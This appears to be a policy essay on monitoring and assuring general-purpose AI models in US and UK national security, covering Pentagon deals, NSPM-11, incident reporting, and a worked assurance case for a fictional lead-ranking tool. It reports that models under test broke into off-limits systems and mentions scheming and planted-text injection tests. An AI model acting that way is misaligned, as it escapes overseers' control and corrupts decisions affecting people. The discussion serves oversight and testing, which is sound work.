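OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Inside OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal and the Three Red Lines on Military AI*, the Pentagon may not use OpenAI's technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" systems. CDO Magazine reports that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate contract.

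Two of the three limits cover the same subjects as those Anthropic refused to drop. Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department* reports a claim that Anthropic had rejected the same compromise. OpenAI wrote that it did not know why Anthropic could not reach the deal, and that it had told the government Anthropic should not be designated a supply-chain risk.

OpenAI argues that its limits are easier to enforce than Anthropic's because it doesn't rely on the contract alone. It runs the models only in the cloud, not aboard a drone or vehicle, and keeps full discretion over the filters. Staff with security clearances also stay involved. OpenAI has tried to restore the developer's filters and staff involvement, both of which had disappeared from this setting in the earlier table.

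If it works as described, this arrangement improves on Claude Gov's, but how much depends on what the cleared staff can see and whether they can stop something they object to. Filters also enforce some of the limits much better than others. A filter can detect a request to write malicious code, but mass surveillance may consist of a million searches that each look harmless. Running a model in the cloud makes it harder to build into a weapon, but does not prevent it from ranking targets for people who fire the weapons themselves.

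In an internal memorandum that later reached the press, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater". OpenAI was a rival that had just taken Anthropic's place, and the judgement depends on how much Amodei knew about the contract. It is still a reasonable warning that the public cannot check the safeguards either.

OpenAI's assurance on autonomous weapons also relies partly on "existing laws, regulation and policy". The government can change its own policy, and three months after the deal, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons.

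For the other seven companies that joined the classified networks in May 2026, the main public evidence is the official phrase "for lawful operational use". It establishes which uses the companies must allow, but not whether any of them can read logs, run filters or send in cleared staff.

### The no-disable clause and safety updates

On 5 June 2026 the president turned much of the Pentagon's position into policy for every national security agency. NSPM-11, the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), tells agencies to make sure, through contracts or other means, that no company is able to "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system that personnel depend on for their missions. The phrase "without Federal Government knowledge and approval" follows the last item, "materially modify".

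The wording can be read in two ways. If the government's approval can excuse everything in the list, a company could keep an off switch that the agency had agreed to. If the phrase about approval applies only to modifications, the company would not be allowed to have an off switch. Under either reading, the clause covers what a company is able to do, so a promise never to interfere would not satisfy it.

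Claude Gov seems to have met this test before it was written, because Anthropic had no access to the deployed model. OpenAI's arrangement is harder to reconcile with the test. A company with full discretion over its filters can block a request that the Pentagon considers lawful, which looks much like preventing use. OpenAI and the Pentagon may have settled this privately, for example by giving the Pentagon a say over changes to the filters, but then OpenAI would no longer have the full discretion it advertised.

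Safety updates can take longer to reach a model on a closed network. Suppose a developer discovers that a phrase hidden in a document makes its model leave names out of summaries. On its public service, the developer could add a filter within hours. On a closed network, it has to tell the agency, which decides whether to accept a filter or wait for a retrained model. A retrained model must be tested again before use. Until that testing is finished, the agency can switch the system off, warn its users, or keep using it despite a flaw that an adversary may also know about.

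This delay already existed on closed networks, but NSPM-11 extends the need for approval to systems that a developer could otherwise have repaired directly. It sets no time limit for the government's decision and has no separate provision for urgent repairs. By contrast, the NSA's 2024 guidance for organisations that run AI systems built by others had stressed the need to update them as risks change, according to Industrial Cyber's *New NSA guidance identifies need to update AI systems*.

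There is also a good safety argument for the clause. A company can make earlier test results worthless by changing a model or its filters without telling anyone. Requiring approval gives the agency a chance to repeat its tests before the change takes effect. This helps only if the agency does repeat them, and the Pentagon's aim of adopting new models within 30 days of release leaves little time for that.

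Agencies must, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the policy, but they can grant exceptions for up to a year. The head of the agency must report each exception to two of the president's advisers within 30 days. The public text does not require a report to Congress. The memorandum also called for a classified annex, so some of the rules may be secret.

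*What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* presents two former officials' assessments of the memorandum. Vinh Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, thinks the clause settles that the government controls a deployed system, but not who decides which uses are acceptable, which could be the company, the executive, the courts or Congress. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity with the Biden administration's policy than the White House admits. Horowitz approves of making commanders accountable but is unsure whether people will trust this administration to apply the rules as written.

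Nguyen's question matters for monitoring because the clause removes one of the few parties outside the government that could have stopped an abusive use. Commanders and agency heads remain responsible for lawful use, but an overseer would want to check their orders.

### Incident reports

A developer or agency that discovers a serious failure has to decide whom to tell. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides for a May 2026 workshop, distinguishes continually sharing lessons among companies, researchers and governments from formally reporting to a designated authority. At the same workshop, Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, were still "sketching the problem space" for the federal government.

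The summer's break-ins by models under test made the matter more urgent. On 20 October the NSA (2026), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, CAISI (under its new name) and other bodies published ten practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of AI models. The practices are meant to help organisations plan for incidents, recognise them, judge their severity, contain them and report them. The agencies "strongly encourage" organisations to adopt them, and single out the people who protect national security systems, but the guidance is voluntary.

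The guidance covers what it calls control incidents, in which an AI agent takes significant actions with real effects that its user did not intend. Examples include contacting systems that are off limits, moving sensitive data and exploiting a flaw to gain access. All four of Anthropic's break-ins would fit this definition, but a mistranslated threat would not, because the model did what the user asked, only badly. NSPM-11 defines incident response more broadly, to include unintentional "performance degradation", but the public text never uses the term again.

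A Senate bill from Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, would make some reports compulsory (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). It would cover companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more, subject to some further conditions, and would give the defence secretary 180 days to write the regulations.

| Duty on the company | Deadline |
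|---|---|
| Report a national security incident, such as theft of a model's weights | 72 hours after discovery |
| Report a material vulnerability or worrying behaviour by a model | 7 days after discovering that it is material |
| Certify that the information it has submitted is still accurate and complete | At least every 90 days |

Companies would also have to disclose who has access to their models' weights, and whether their models have evaded safeguards or acted without being prompted. The Pentagon would know much more about its suppliers, and some of the disclosures would help an agency decide which behaviour to test for.

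The bill's reporting deadlines would be weaker than they appear because they run from discovery. Anthropic took seven months to find the earliest of its four break-ins, and a company that looks less carefully will have less to report. The contract-size threshold may also miss some important suppliers, unless the bill's other conditions cover them. Claude reached the Pentagon through partners such as Palantir, and a developer in that position could supply a crucial model without a large contract of its own.

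The bigger gap is that these reports go from the company to the Pentagon. The company cannot see failures on a closed network, so it cannot report them. If an analyst at an intelligence agency finds that a model has been leaving names out of summaries, neither the October guidance nor the bill, as Vincent describes it, requires the agency to tell the developer, other agencies that use the same model, or Congress. The developer could then keep selling the model without knowing about a fault that one of its customers has found.

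The bill was a proposal when Vincent reported on it on 8 October. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, the senators will have to introduce it again. Congress could also act through the annual defence authorisation act, and Nguyen and Horowitz both want it to use this year's. Nguyen wants Congress to write into law the revised rules on autonomous weapons, the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance and the memorandum's provisions on assurance and accountability, and to fund independent evaluation. A statute would be harder to reverse than a memorandum, which the next president can replace, as this one replaced President Biden's.

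### British arrangements

Britain has published much less about who monitors general-purpose models in its armed forces. Its National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ, was one of the NSA's partners on the 2024 guidance for running AI systems. A British agency also joined the FBI and others in issuing advice on how to protect the data AI systems use, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025). Neither document requires anyone to report a failure.

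An outside body, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), inspects the intelligence agencies, including their use of AI to analyse intercepted messages. If a British official used such a system to find a journalist's contacts, IPCO's inspectors could ask to see the records. A tool that an army headquarters uses for planning would normally fall outside IPCO's remit, because it involves no covert powers. It is not public whether the Ministry of Defence lets its suppliers read logs or requires its units to report a model's errors.

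British forces that use American models also depend on the US government. NSPM-11 protects systems that American personnel rely on, so a British ministry would need its own contract clause to stop a supplier from changing or disabling a model. That clause would not bind the US government, which, according to the Brennan Center, had already cut foreigners off from Claude Fable 5. A model already installed on a closed British network would probably have kept running through that cutoff, but the ministry could not have counted on getting the next version.

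## What an assurance standard for ethical use would need to specify

An assurance standard specifies what an agency must show before it uses a system, who judges the evidence, and what to do if the system later fails. The agency usually presents its evidence as an assurance case, a structured argument that the system is acceptable for a stated use and setting. The American and British governments have each written rules that cover parts of such a standard, and researchers have proposed ways to fill some of the gaps.

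### American rules after June 2026

In NSPM-11, the White House requires national security agencies to make sure that the AI they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. A reliable system performs as required, without failure, under given conditions. A robust system maintains a level of performance in varied circumstances, including conditions its designers did not intend it for. A system is steerable if people can shape its internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives, and controllable if they can monitor what it does and correct it when necessary.

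An agency cannot test a system against these definitions until someone sets specific requirements. A translation tool performs "as required" only if someone has decided how many mistranslations are acceptable, and in which dialects. Steerability also depends on whose objectives the system pursues, because a model that follows every instruction would count as steerable even if an official used it to list a journalist's contacts.

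The White House left the details to later documents. The Committee on National Security Systems and the president's budget office had until 3 September 2026 to issue a policy for governing AI in national security systems, including reporting requirements. The defence secretary, acting through the NSA director, and the director of national intelligence had until 3 October to submit standard TEVV methods. They only had to send the methods to two officials, who review them before publication "where appropriate", so the lack of a public copy would not prove the work was late.

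NSPM-11 also calls for a plan for a national security AI test range, if money is available. The range could matter more than the definitions, because agencies need somewhere to test models on realistic classified material.

The memorandum replaced one that President Biden had issued in October 2024, together with a companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). The framework banned some uses and classed others as "high-impact". Stars and Stripes (2024) reported that the banned uses included systems that would violate constitutional civil rights or automate the deployment of nuclear weapons. Axios' *White House lays out AI national security guidance* (2024) gave the suppression of free speech as another example.

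For high-impact uses, agencies had to assess the risks, test the system in a realistic context, train its operators and provide human oversight, according to DataGuidance. They also had to list these uses every year and set up an AI governance board.

NSPM-11 keeps a few prohibitions. Agencies may not use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". The surveillance ban adds little, since the law already prohibited unlawful surveillance. The public text has no high-impact category and does not mention nuclear weapons, though other rules may still cover them.

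The high-impact category could return through the governance policy, because NSPM-11 directs the policy's drafters to stay as close as is appropriate to M-25-21, the budget office's 2025 guidance for civilian agencies. That guidance requires testing, impact assessments and monitoring for high-impact AI.

Congress had already asked for similar work. According to Apollo Research's *Seven Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025), the defence bill that the House passed in December 2025 required the Pentagon to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models, and required the intelligence agencies' chief AI officer to set testing standards in proportion to risk.

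### The directive on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) aims to reduce the chance that an autonomous weapon attacks something its operators did not intend to attack. It requires senior officials to review certain weapons, but the deputy secretary can waive the reviews "in cases of urgent military need", as Breaking Defense reported. AGORA, a database of AI rules, lists a legislative provision that would require the Pentagon to notify Congress of each waiver within 30 days.

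NSPM-11 ordered an update of the directive by 3 September, but no revised version appears to have been published by early December 2026. The 2023 text incorporates the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI but has no specific protocols for testing AI, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

For general-purpose models, the most important question is what counts as a weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that combines sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. A language model that helps officers rank targets probably falls outside the directive today, because a person decides whether to fire. Under CSIS's proposal, the combined software would need the same kind of scrutiny as a missile. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) favours a more modest update of the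 definitions.

In June, Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep lethal force under human authority (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). But witnesses told Congress in September that human approval might not ensure real control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). A rule that requires approval should therefore also specify how long the person has to decide and what evidence they see.

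### British rules and two proposals

The UK Ministry of Defence has published much more detailed rules in *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). Each project team must define the conditions in which its system will operate, set performance targets for those conditions, and then show that the system meets the targets. The more harm a failure would do, the more confident the team must be that the system meets them.

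Each major part of the ministry appoints a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who must ensure that every project has suitable assurance. The riskiest projects go to a senior committee or to ministers. Teams must keep monitoring each system after approval. If it behaves outside acceptable bounds, ethical or otherwise, they must take it out of use until someone at the right level has reviewed it. Documents made with AI must also be labelled as such, which would help a minister reading an intelligence summary.

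Some of these rules fit general-purpose models badly. Teams must document the origin of all training and testing data, which a buyer cannot do for a commercial model trained on web text. The ministry lets teams adapt the rules where compliance is impossible, provided they assess the added risk. Such exceptions could easily become normal practice for commercial language models.

The directive also excludes common office tools, such as Microsoft's Copilot, if their output carries little risk. This is sensible for travel forms, but staff may later use the same assistant to summarise intelligence. The rules also do not bind MI5 or GCHQ, because neither is part of the Ministry of Defence.

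For *Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security*, Powell and Oswald (2024) interviewed 28 people from government, industry and universities and held a workshop with 11 industry representatives. They designed a two-stage assurance process for intelligence agencies. The supplier and the agency first build the assurance case together. Reviewers then decide whether the evidence is good enough, and contracts give the reviewers the right to see what they need.

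The assurance case is a "system card" with six parts, covering a summary, the mission and its legal basis, the supply chain, performance and security, ethics, and plans for later reviews. The agency has to explain why it needs AI instead of another method, and suppliers have to support their claims with evidence. One government interviewee complained that on existing model cards people can "just write down an opinion".

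Powell and Oswald set no pass marks, so an agency could fill in the whole card and still not know whether a 3% error rate was acceptable. They left detailed guidance on evidence for later work.

Pistillo and Stix of Apollo Research tell agencies to set acceptable failure rates before testing. An agency that sees the results first may be tempted to choose a limit the system already meets. Pistillo and Stix are mainly concerned with scheming, where a model hides that it is pursuing goals its users did not intend. They accept that nobody can yet set a precise threshold for scheming, and suggest using the rates to identify what is clearly intolerable. Setting limits in advance works better for mistranslations and missed reports, which an agency can count.

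They also recommend testing the restrictions around a model as if the model were trying to get past them. If a prototype exceeds the agreed failure rates, the Pentagon should refuse the follow-on production contract. This gives the supplier a strong financial reason to care about the results.

| Text | Main requirement | Who checks | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSPM-11 | Reliable, robust, steerable and controllable systems, used lawfully | The agencies, with methods from the Pentagon and intelligence leadership | No stated penalty for a single failing system |
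| Biden-era framework | Banned uses, and minimum practices for high-impact ones | The agency and its governance board | No longer applies |
| JSP 936 | Performance targets, ethical risk assessment and monitoring | A senior officer, with riskier projects going higher | The team must take the system out of use |
| Powell and Oswald | A six-part card with evidence for each claim | Reviewers separate from those who filled it in | Reviewers withhold approval or require changes |
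| Pistillo and Stix | Failure rates set before testing | The agency's testers | The supplier gets no follow-on contract |

### Exemptions in European law

General AI laws mostly do not cover defence and national security. The European Union's AI Act, for example, does not apply to AI systems that organisations supply or use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption covers private companies as well as government agencies. If a police force later uses the same system for ordinary law enforcement, the Act applies to that use.

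The Act still places duties on developers that sell general-purpose models in the EU, even if they also supply armed forces. A defence buyer may therefore get useful documents about the public version of a model, but these would contain little about a version altered for classified work.

The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which Britain and the United States signed in September 2024, does not cover national defence. Governments also do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, on the understanding that those activities comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions. Britain remains bound by the European Convention on Human Rights when its agencies use AI, but that convention sets no error limits for software.

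### What the standard has to settle

An approval for "Gemini" or "intelligence analysis" is too broad to test. The standard should first require each approval to specify the task and the model's version, instructions, tools, document collections, safeguards and users. These details matter because one sentence in the instructions changed GPT-6 Astra's rate of attacks on outside targets by a factor of thirty.

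The approval should also list related uses that it forbids. For example, an approval for software that links records would forbid using it to find a journalist's sources. A general ban on unlawful surveillance gives an officer too little guidance. The system should block forbidden uses where possible and otherwise alert someone outside the user's unit.

The standard should also cover British human rights law, which requires an intrusion on someone's privacy to be necessary for a legitimate aim and proportionate to it. For an AI tool, the agency should explain why a less intrusive method would not work and use the real base rate to estimate how many unconnected people the tool will flag.

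Proportionality means something different in the law of war, where it concerns civilian harm. American privacy law uses other tests, such as whether a search is reasonable. A standard that simply requires "proportionate" use would leave staff unsure which test to apply.

Error limits should depend on the harm an error would cause. An agency can set a limit by dividing the number of harmful errors it would tolerate in a year by the number of decisions made in that year. Suppose a tool handles 2,000 records a day, or 730,000 a year, and the agency will tolerate at most one wrongful surveillance case a year. If every false link led to surveillance, the limit would be one false link in 730,000 records. Showing with 95% confidence that the tool meets this limit would take about 2.2 million independent tests without a failure.

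No agency is likely to have that many realistic test cases, so agencies should stop errors from leading directly to harm, for example by requiring independent evidence before anyone acts on a link. They can then test how often false links get past that check. A delayed report usually does less harm, so an agency can often set a limit of a few per cent and test it directly.

The test data should come from the agency's own work and match the languages, document types and quality of the material the tool will handle. JSP 936 requires separate data for training, for the developers' tests and for final verification, so that nobody adjusts the system to the data it will be tested on. The ministry also notes that rare cases may need extra weight in the data. This helps measure how many of them the tool misses, but the agency must then use the real base rate to recalculate the share of flags that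 are correct.

One named official should be accountable for each approval. NSPM-11 makes commanders, directors and agency heads accountable, but the head of a large agency cannot follow hundreds of systems. The named official needs enough time and technical help to understand the evidence, and the authority to refuse approval. When the official changes jobs, a successor should accept the remaining risks in writing.

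After approval, the system should log each input, output and action, along with the user and the exact version of the system. Powell and Oswald add that contracts should require a way to preserve a snapshot of the system when harm occurs. Without a snapshot, investigators may have to examine a newer version that no longer makes the same mistake.

The agency should retest whenever the model, instructions, tools or safeguards change. A new source of documents, a serious incident or a sudden rise in corrections by staff should also trigger a retest. Each approval needs an expiry date because the material can change gradually without triggering a retest.

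Finally, a reviewer who does not depend on the tool should examine the evidence and be able to withdraw approval. This power is of little use if the agency depends on the tool as heavily as the Pentagon did on Claude, which took about seven months to replace. The standard should therefore require a fallback method that staff practise using, so that the reviewer can stop a faulty system the same day.

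### A worked assurance case

Suppose a fictional agency wants to use a commercial model on a closed network to rank counterterrorism leads, and calls the tool Heron. About 2,000 leads arrive overnight. Analysts read the first 500 by 11 a.m. and the rest by evening. About two leads a day turn out to be urgent, and the agency wants analysts to read those by 11 a.m. A duty officer currently sorts the leads by subject line, and analysts don't reach about 10% of the urgent ones until after 11.

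**Claim.** Heron may set the order in which analysts read the overnight leads, because it puts at least 95% of the urgent ones in the first 500 and does not treat people differently because of their names.

Heron changes only the order in which analysts read leads. Since they read every lead the same day, a bad ranking usually only delays a lead by several hours. The agency already holds the leads lawfully and would read them anyway, so Heron adds little intrusion. A high rank alone cannot justify surveillance, but analysts may look harder at the leads they read first, so the ranking also has to be fair.

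**Evidence.** The agency set its limits before running four tests. It mixed 600 old leads that had proved urgent into queues from ordinary days, and counted a lead as late if Heron ranked it outside the top 500.

| Test | Limit | Result | Limit met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 560 urgent leads in major languages | At most 5% late | 11 late (2.0%) | Yes |
| 40 urgent leads in one dialect | At most 5% late | 7 late (17.5%) | No |
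| 300 urgent leads with planted text telling Heron to rank them last | At most 1% late because of the text | None | Yes |
| 500 leads copied with only the names changed | At most 1% cross the line between the first 500 and the rest | 25 crossed it (5.0%) | No |

The agency can be 95% confident that the true rate of late leads in the major languages is below about 3.2%. A single limit for all 600 urgent leads would have hidden the failure in the dialect, because Heron would have passed comfortably with 18 late (3.0%). Changing the names moved 25 leads across the cutoff for the first 500, and 23 of those moved into the first 500 when the person had an Arabic name.

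For the next 30 days, Heron ranked the live queue without showing anyone the results. Analysts worked as before and found 60 urgent leads among 60,000. Heron had ranked 57 of them in the first 500 for their day, so the other three, or 5%, would have been late. Sixty cases are too few to confirm the limit, but they don't suggest that live material is much harder than the old leads. Of the 15,000 leads that Heron ranked in the first 500 each day, fewer than four in 1,000 were urgent, so a high rank is very weak evidence that a particular person is dangerous.

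Heron fails on text in the dialect, and names affect its output. The planted-text test used tricks the agency already knew, and a foreign intelligence service could invent others. The set of old leads also includes only those that someone eventually recognised as urgent.

The named official, the agency's deputy head of operations, refuses general approval but allows a six-month trial with conditions. Leads in the dialect go straight to linguists. Other software checks names against the list of known suspects, then hides them from Heron. Because hiding the names changes the system, the team must repeat the tests before the trial starts. Officers may not mention a lead's rank in a surveillance request.

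Approval ends if the model changes, or if staff cuts mean that analysts no longer read every lead the same day. Without those analysts, a low-ranked lead could go unread, and the argument for approval would no longer hold. An inspector from outside the unit checks the logs every month and can suspend Heron at any time. The duty officer would then go back to sorting leads by subject line.

### The objection that standards slow adoption

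The Trump White House's *Fact Sheet* on NSPM-11 says that the Biden memorandum "burdened American AI adoption with ideological mandates" and encouraged dependence on single vendors.

Delay can do harm. If a review held up Heron for six months, about 360 urgent leads would arrive in that time. The duty officer's method would leave about 36 of them until after 11 a.m., while Heron would leave about 11 if its error rate matched its tests. The delay would therefore leave about 25 more urgent leads waiting, and one of them might concern an attack planned for that day.

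The fact sheet gives no figures for how much the old rules slowed adoption. The Biden memorandum formally remained in force until June 2026. By then GenAI.mil had more than a million users and eight companies had agreements for classified networks, so the rules did not stop adoption, but much of that growth was in office work that would not have counted as high-impact.

A standard can also save time if the agency keeps its test cases. Collecting and labelling 600 old leads might take months, but running a new model on them should take much less time. Without a stored test set, an agency probably can't meet the Pentagon's 30-day target for new models and still have any idea how they perform on the mission. The Belfer Center describes a toolkit for reusing test results across similar uses, which could save more time. Reusing results is risky, however, when two uses have similar descriptions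 but involve different languages or harms.

The cost would still fall unevenly on suppliers. Powell and Oswald's interviewees worried that assurance would favour large companies that can afford the paperwork. Agencies could reduce this burden by running the tests themselves and asking small suppliers only for information the agency cannot find itself. They should also keep the full process for uses that can seriously harm someone, and require much less for uses such as filling in travel forms.

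### The objection that nobody can check a secret standard

An agency could write an excellent standard, classify it and then ignore it. NSPM-11 allows classified testing methods and a classified annex, so outsiders may never see the most important rules. As is normal for a presidential memorandum, it also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, which removes another possible check.

Some of the secrecy is justified, because suppliers could train their models on published test cases, and a foreign intelligence service that knew Heron's results would write its messages in the dialect. Neither reason applies to the structure of the standard. JSP 936 is public, although it refers to internal policies that are not, and it shows that a defence ministry can publish its requirements for teams without revealing its systems' capabilities.

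A government could publish which uses it forbids, which official positions are responsible for approvals, and what triggers retesting. It could also report how many systems it approved, refused and withdrew each year. If it never refused or withdrew any, legislators would have good reason to ask how strict the reviews were.

Reviewers with security clearances would have to check the rest. Powell and Oswald's interviewees generally did not see independent oversight bodies as essential to assurance, though some thought the idea deserved more attention. Powell and Oswald themselves warn that internal assessors may end up "marking your own homework favourably". Outside inspection seems essential on a closed network, where the developer and independent researchers see nothing. Inspectors would need to run their own test cases, because an agency's summary of its results could leave out the failures.

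### The objection that "lawful" does not mean "ethical"

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American civil liberties group, objected that NSPM-11 replaced concrete protections with general promises. EPIC pointed out in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum has no equivalent of the old framework's banned and high-impact uses. EPIC also criticised the memorandum's references to the privacy of "American citizens", because many constitutional and privacy protections also cover noncitizens in the United States.

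EPIC is right about what the memorandum lacks, though the governance policy had not yet been issued when EPIC wrote. The memorandum's wording about citizens cannot take away anyone's constitutional rights, but it could still affect practice. Agencies base their own rules on the memorandum, and a developer told to protect citizens' data may build a filter that does not cover anyone else's.

Both texts say little about foreigners abroad, who are the subject of most foreign intelligence work. JSP 936 goes further by telling teams to identify everyone a system affects, including "targets of military action", and to assess its impact on each group. A standard for ethical use should also cover foreigners abroad, because a wrong link can lead to a raid on the wrong house whatever the family's nationality.

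The standard should do more than tell officers to behave ethically, because the administration could reasonably object that "ethical" is too vague and that elected leaders, not companies or software testers, should decide what the armed forces may do. But elected leaders can also forbid things that the law allows. The Pentagon's own ethical principles for AI, for example, go beyond legal compliance.

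Powell and Oswald put legal compliance and ethics in separate parts of the card, with ethics building on the law. One of their interviewees said, "Just because it is legal, doesn't mean it is moral." For example, if an agency may lawfully read public posts about a protest, it could use a model to turn those posts into files on everyone who attended, covering their friends, religion and health. Each search might be lawful, but the files could frighten people away from protesting.

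A standard can put such a case on its list of forbidden uses, whether or not a court has ruled on it. People will disagree about what belongs on the list, and elected officials should settle those disagreements. An agency that later wanted to build such files would first have to ask those officials to change the list.
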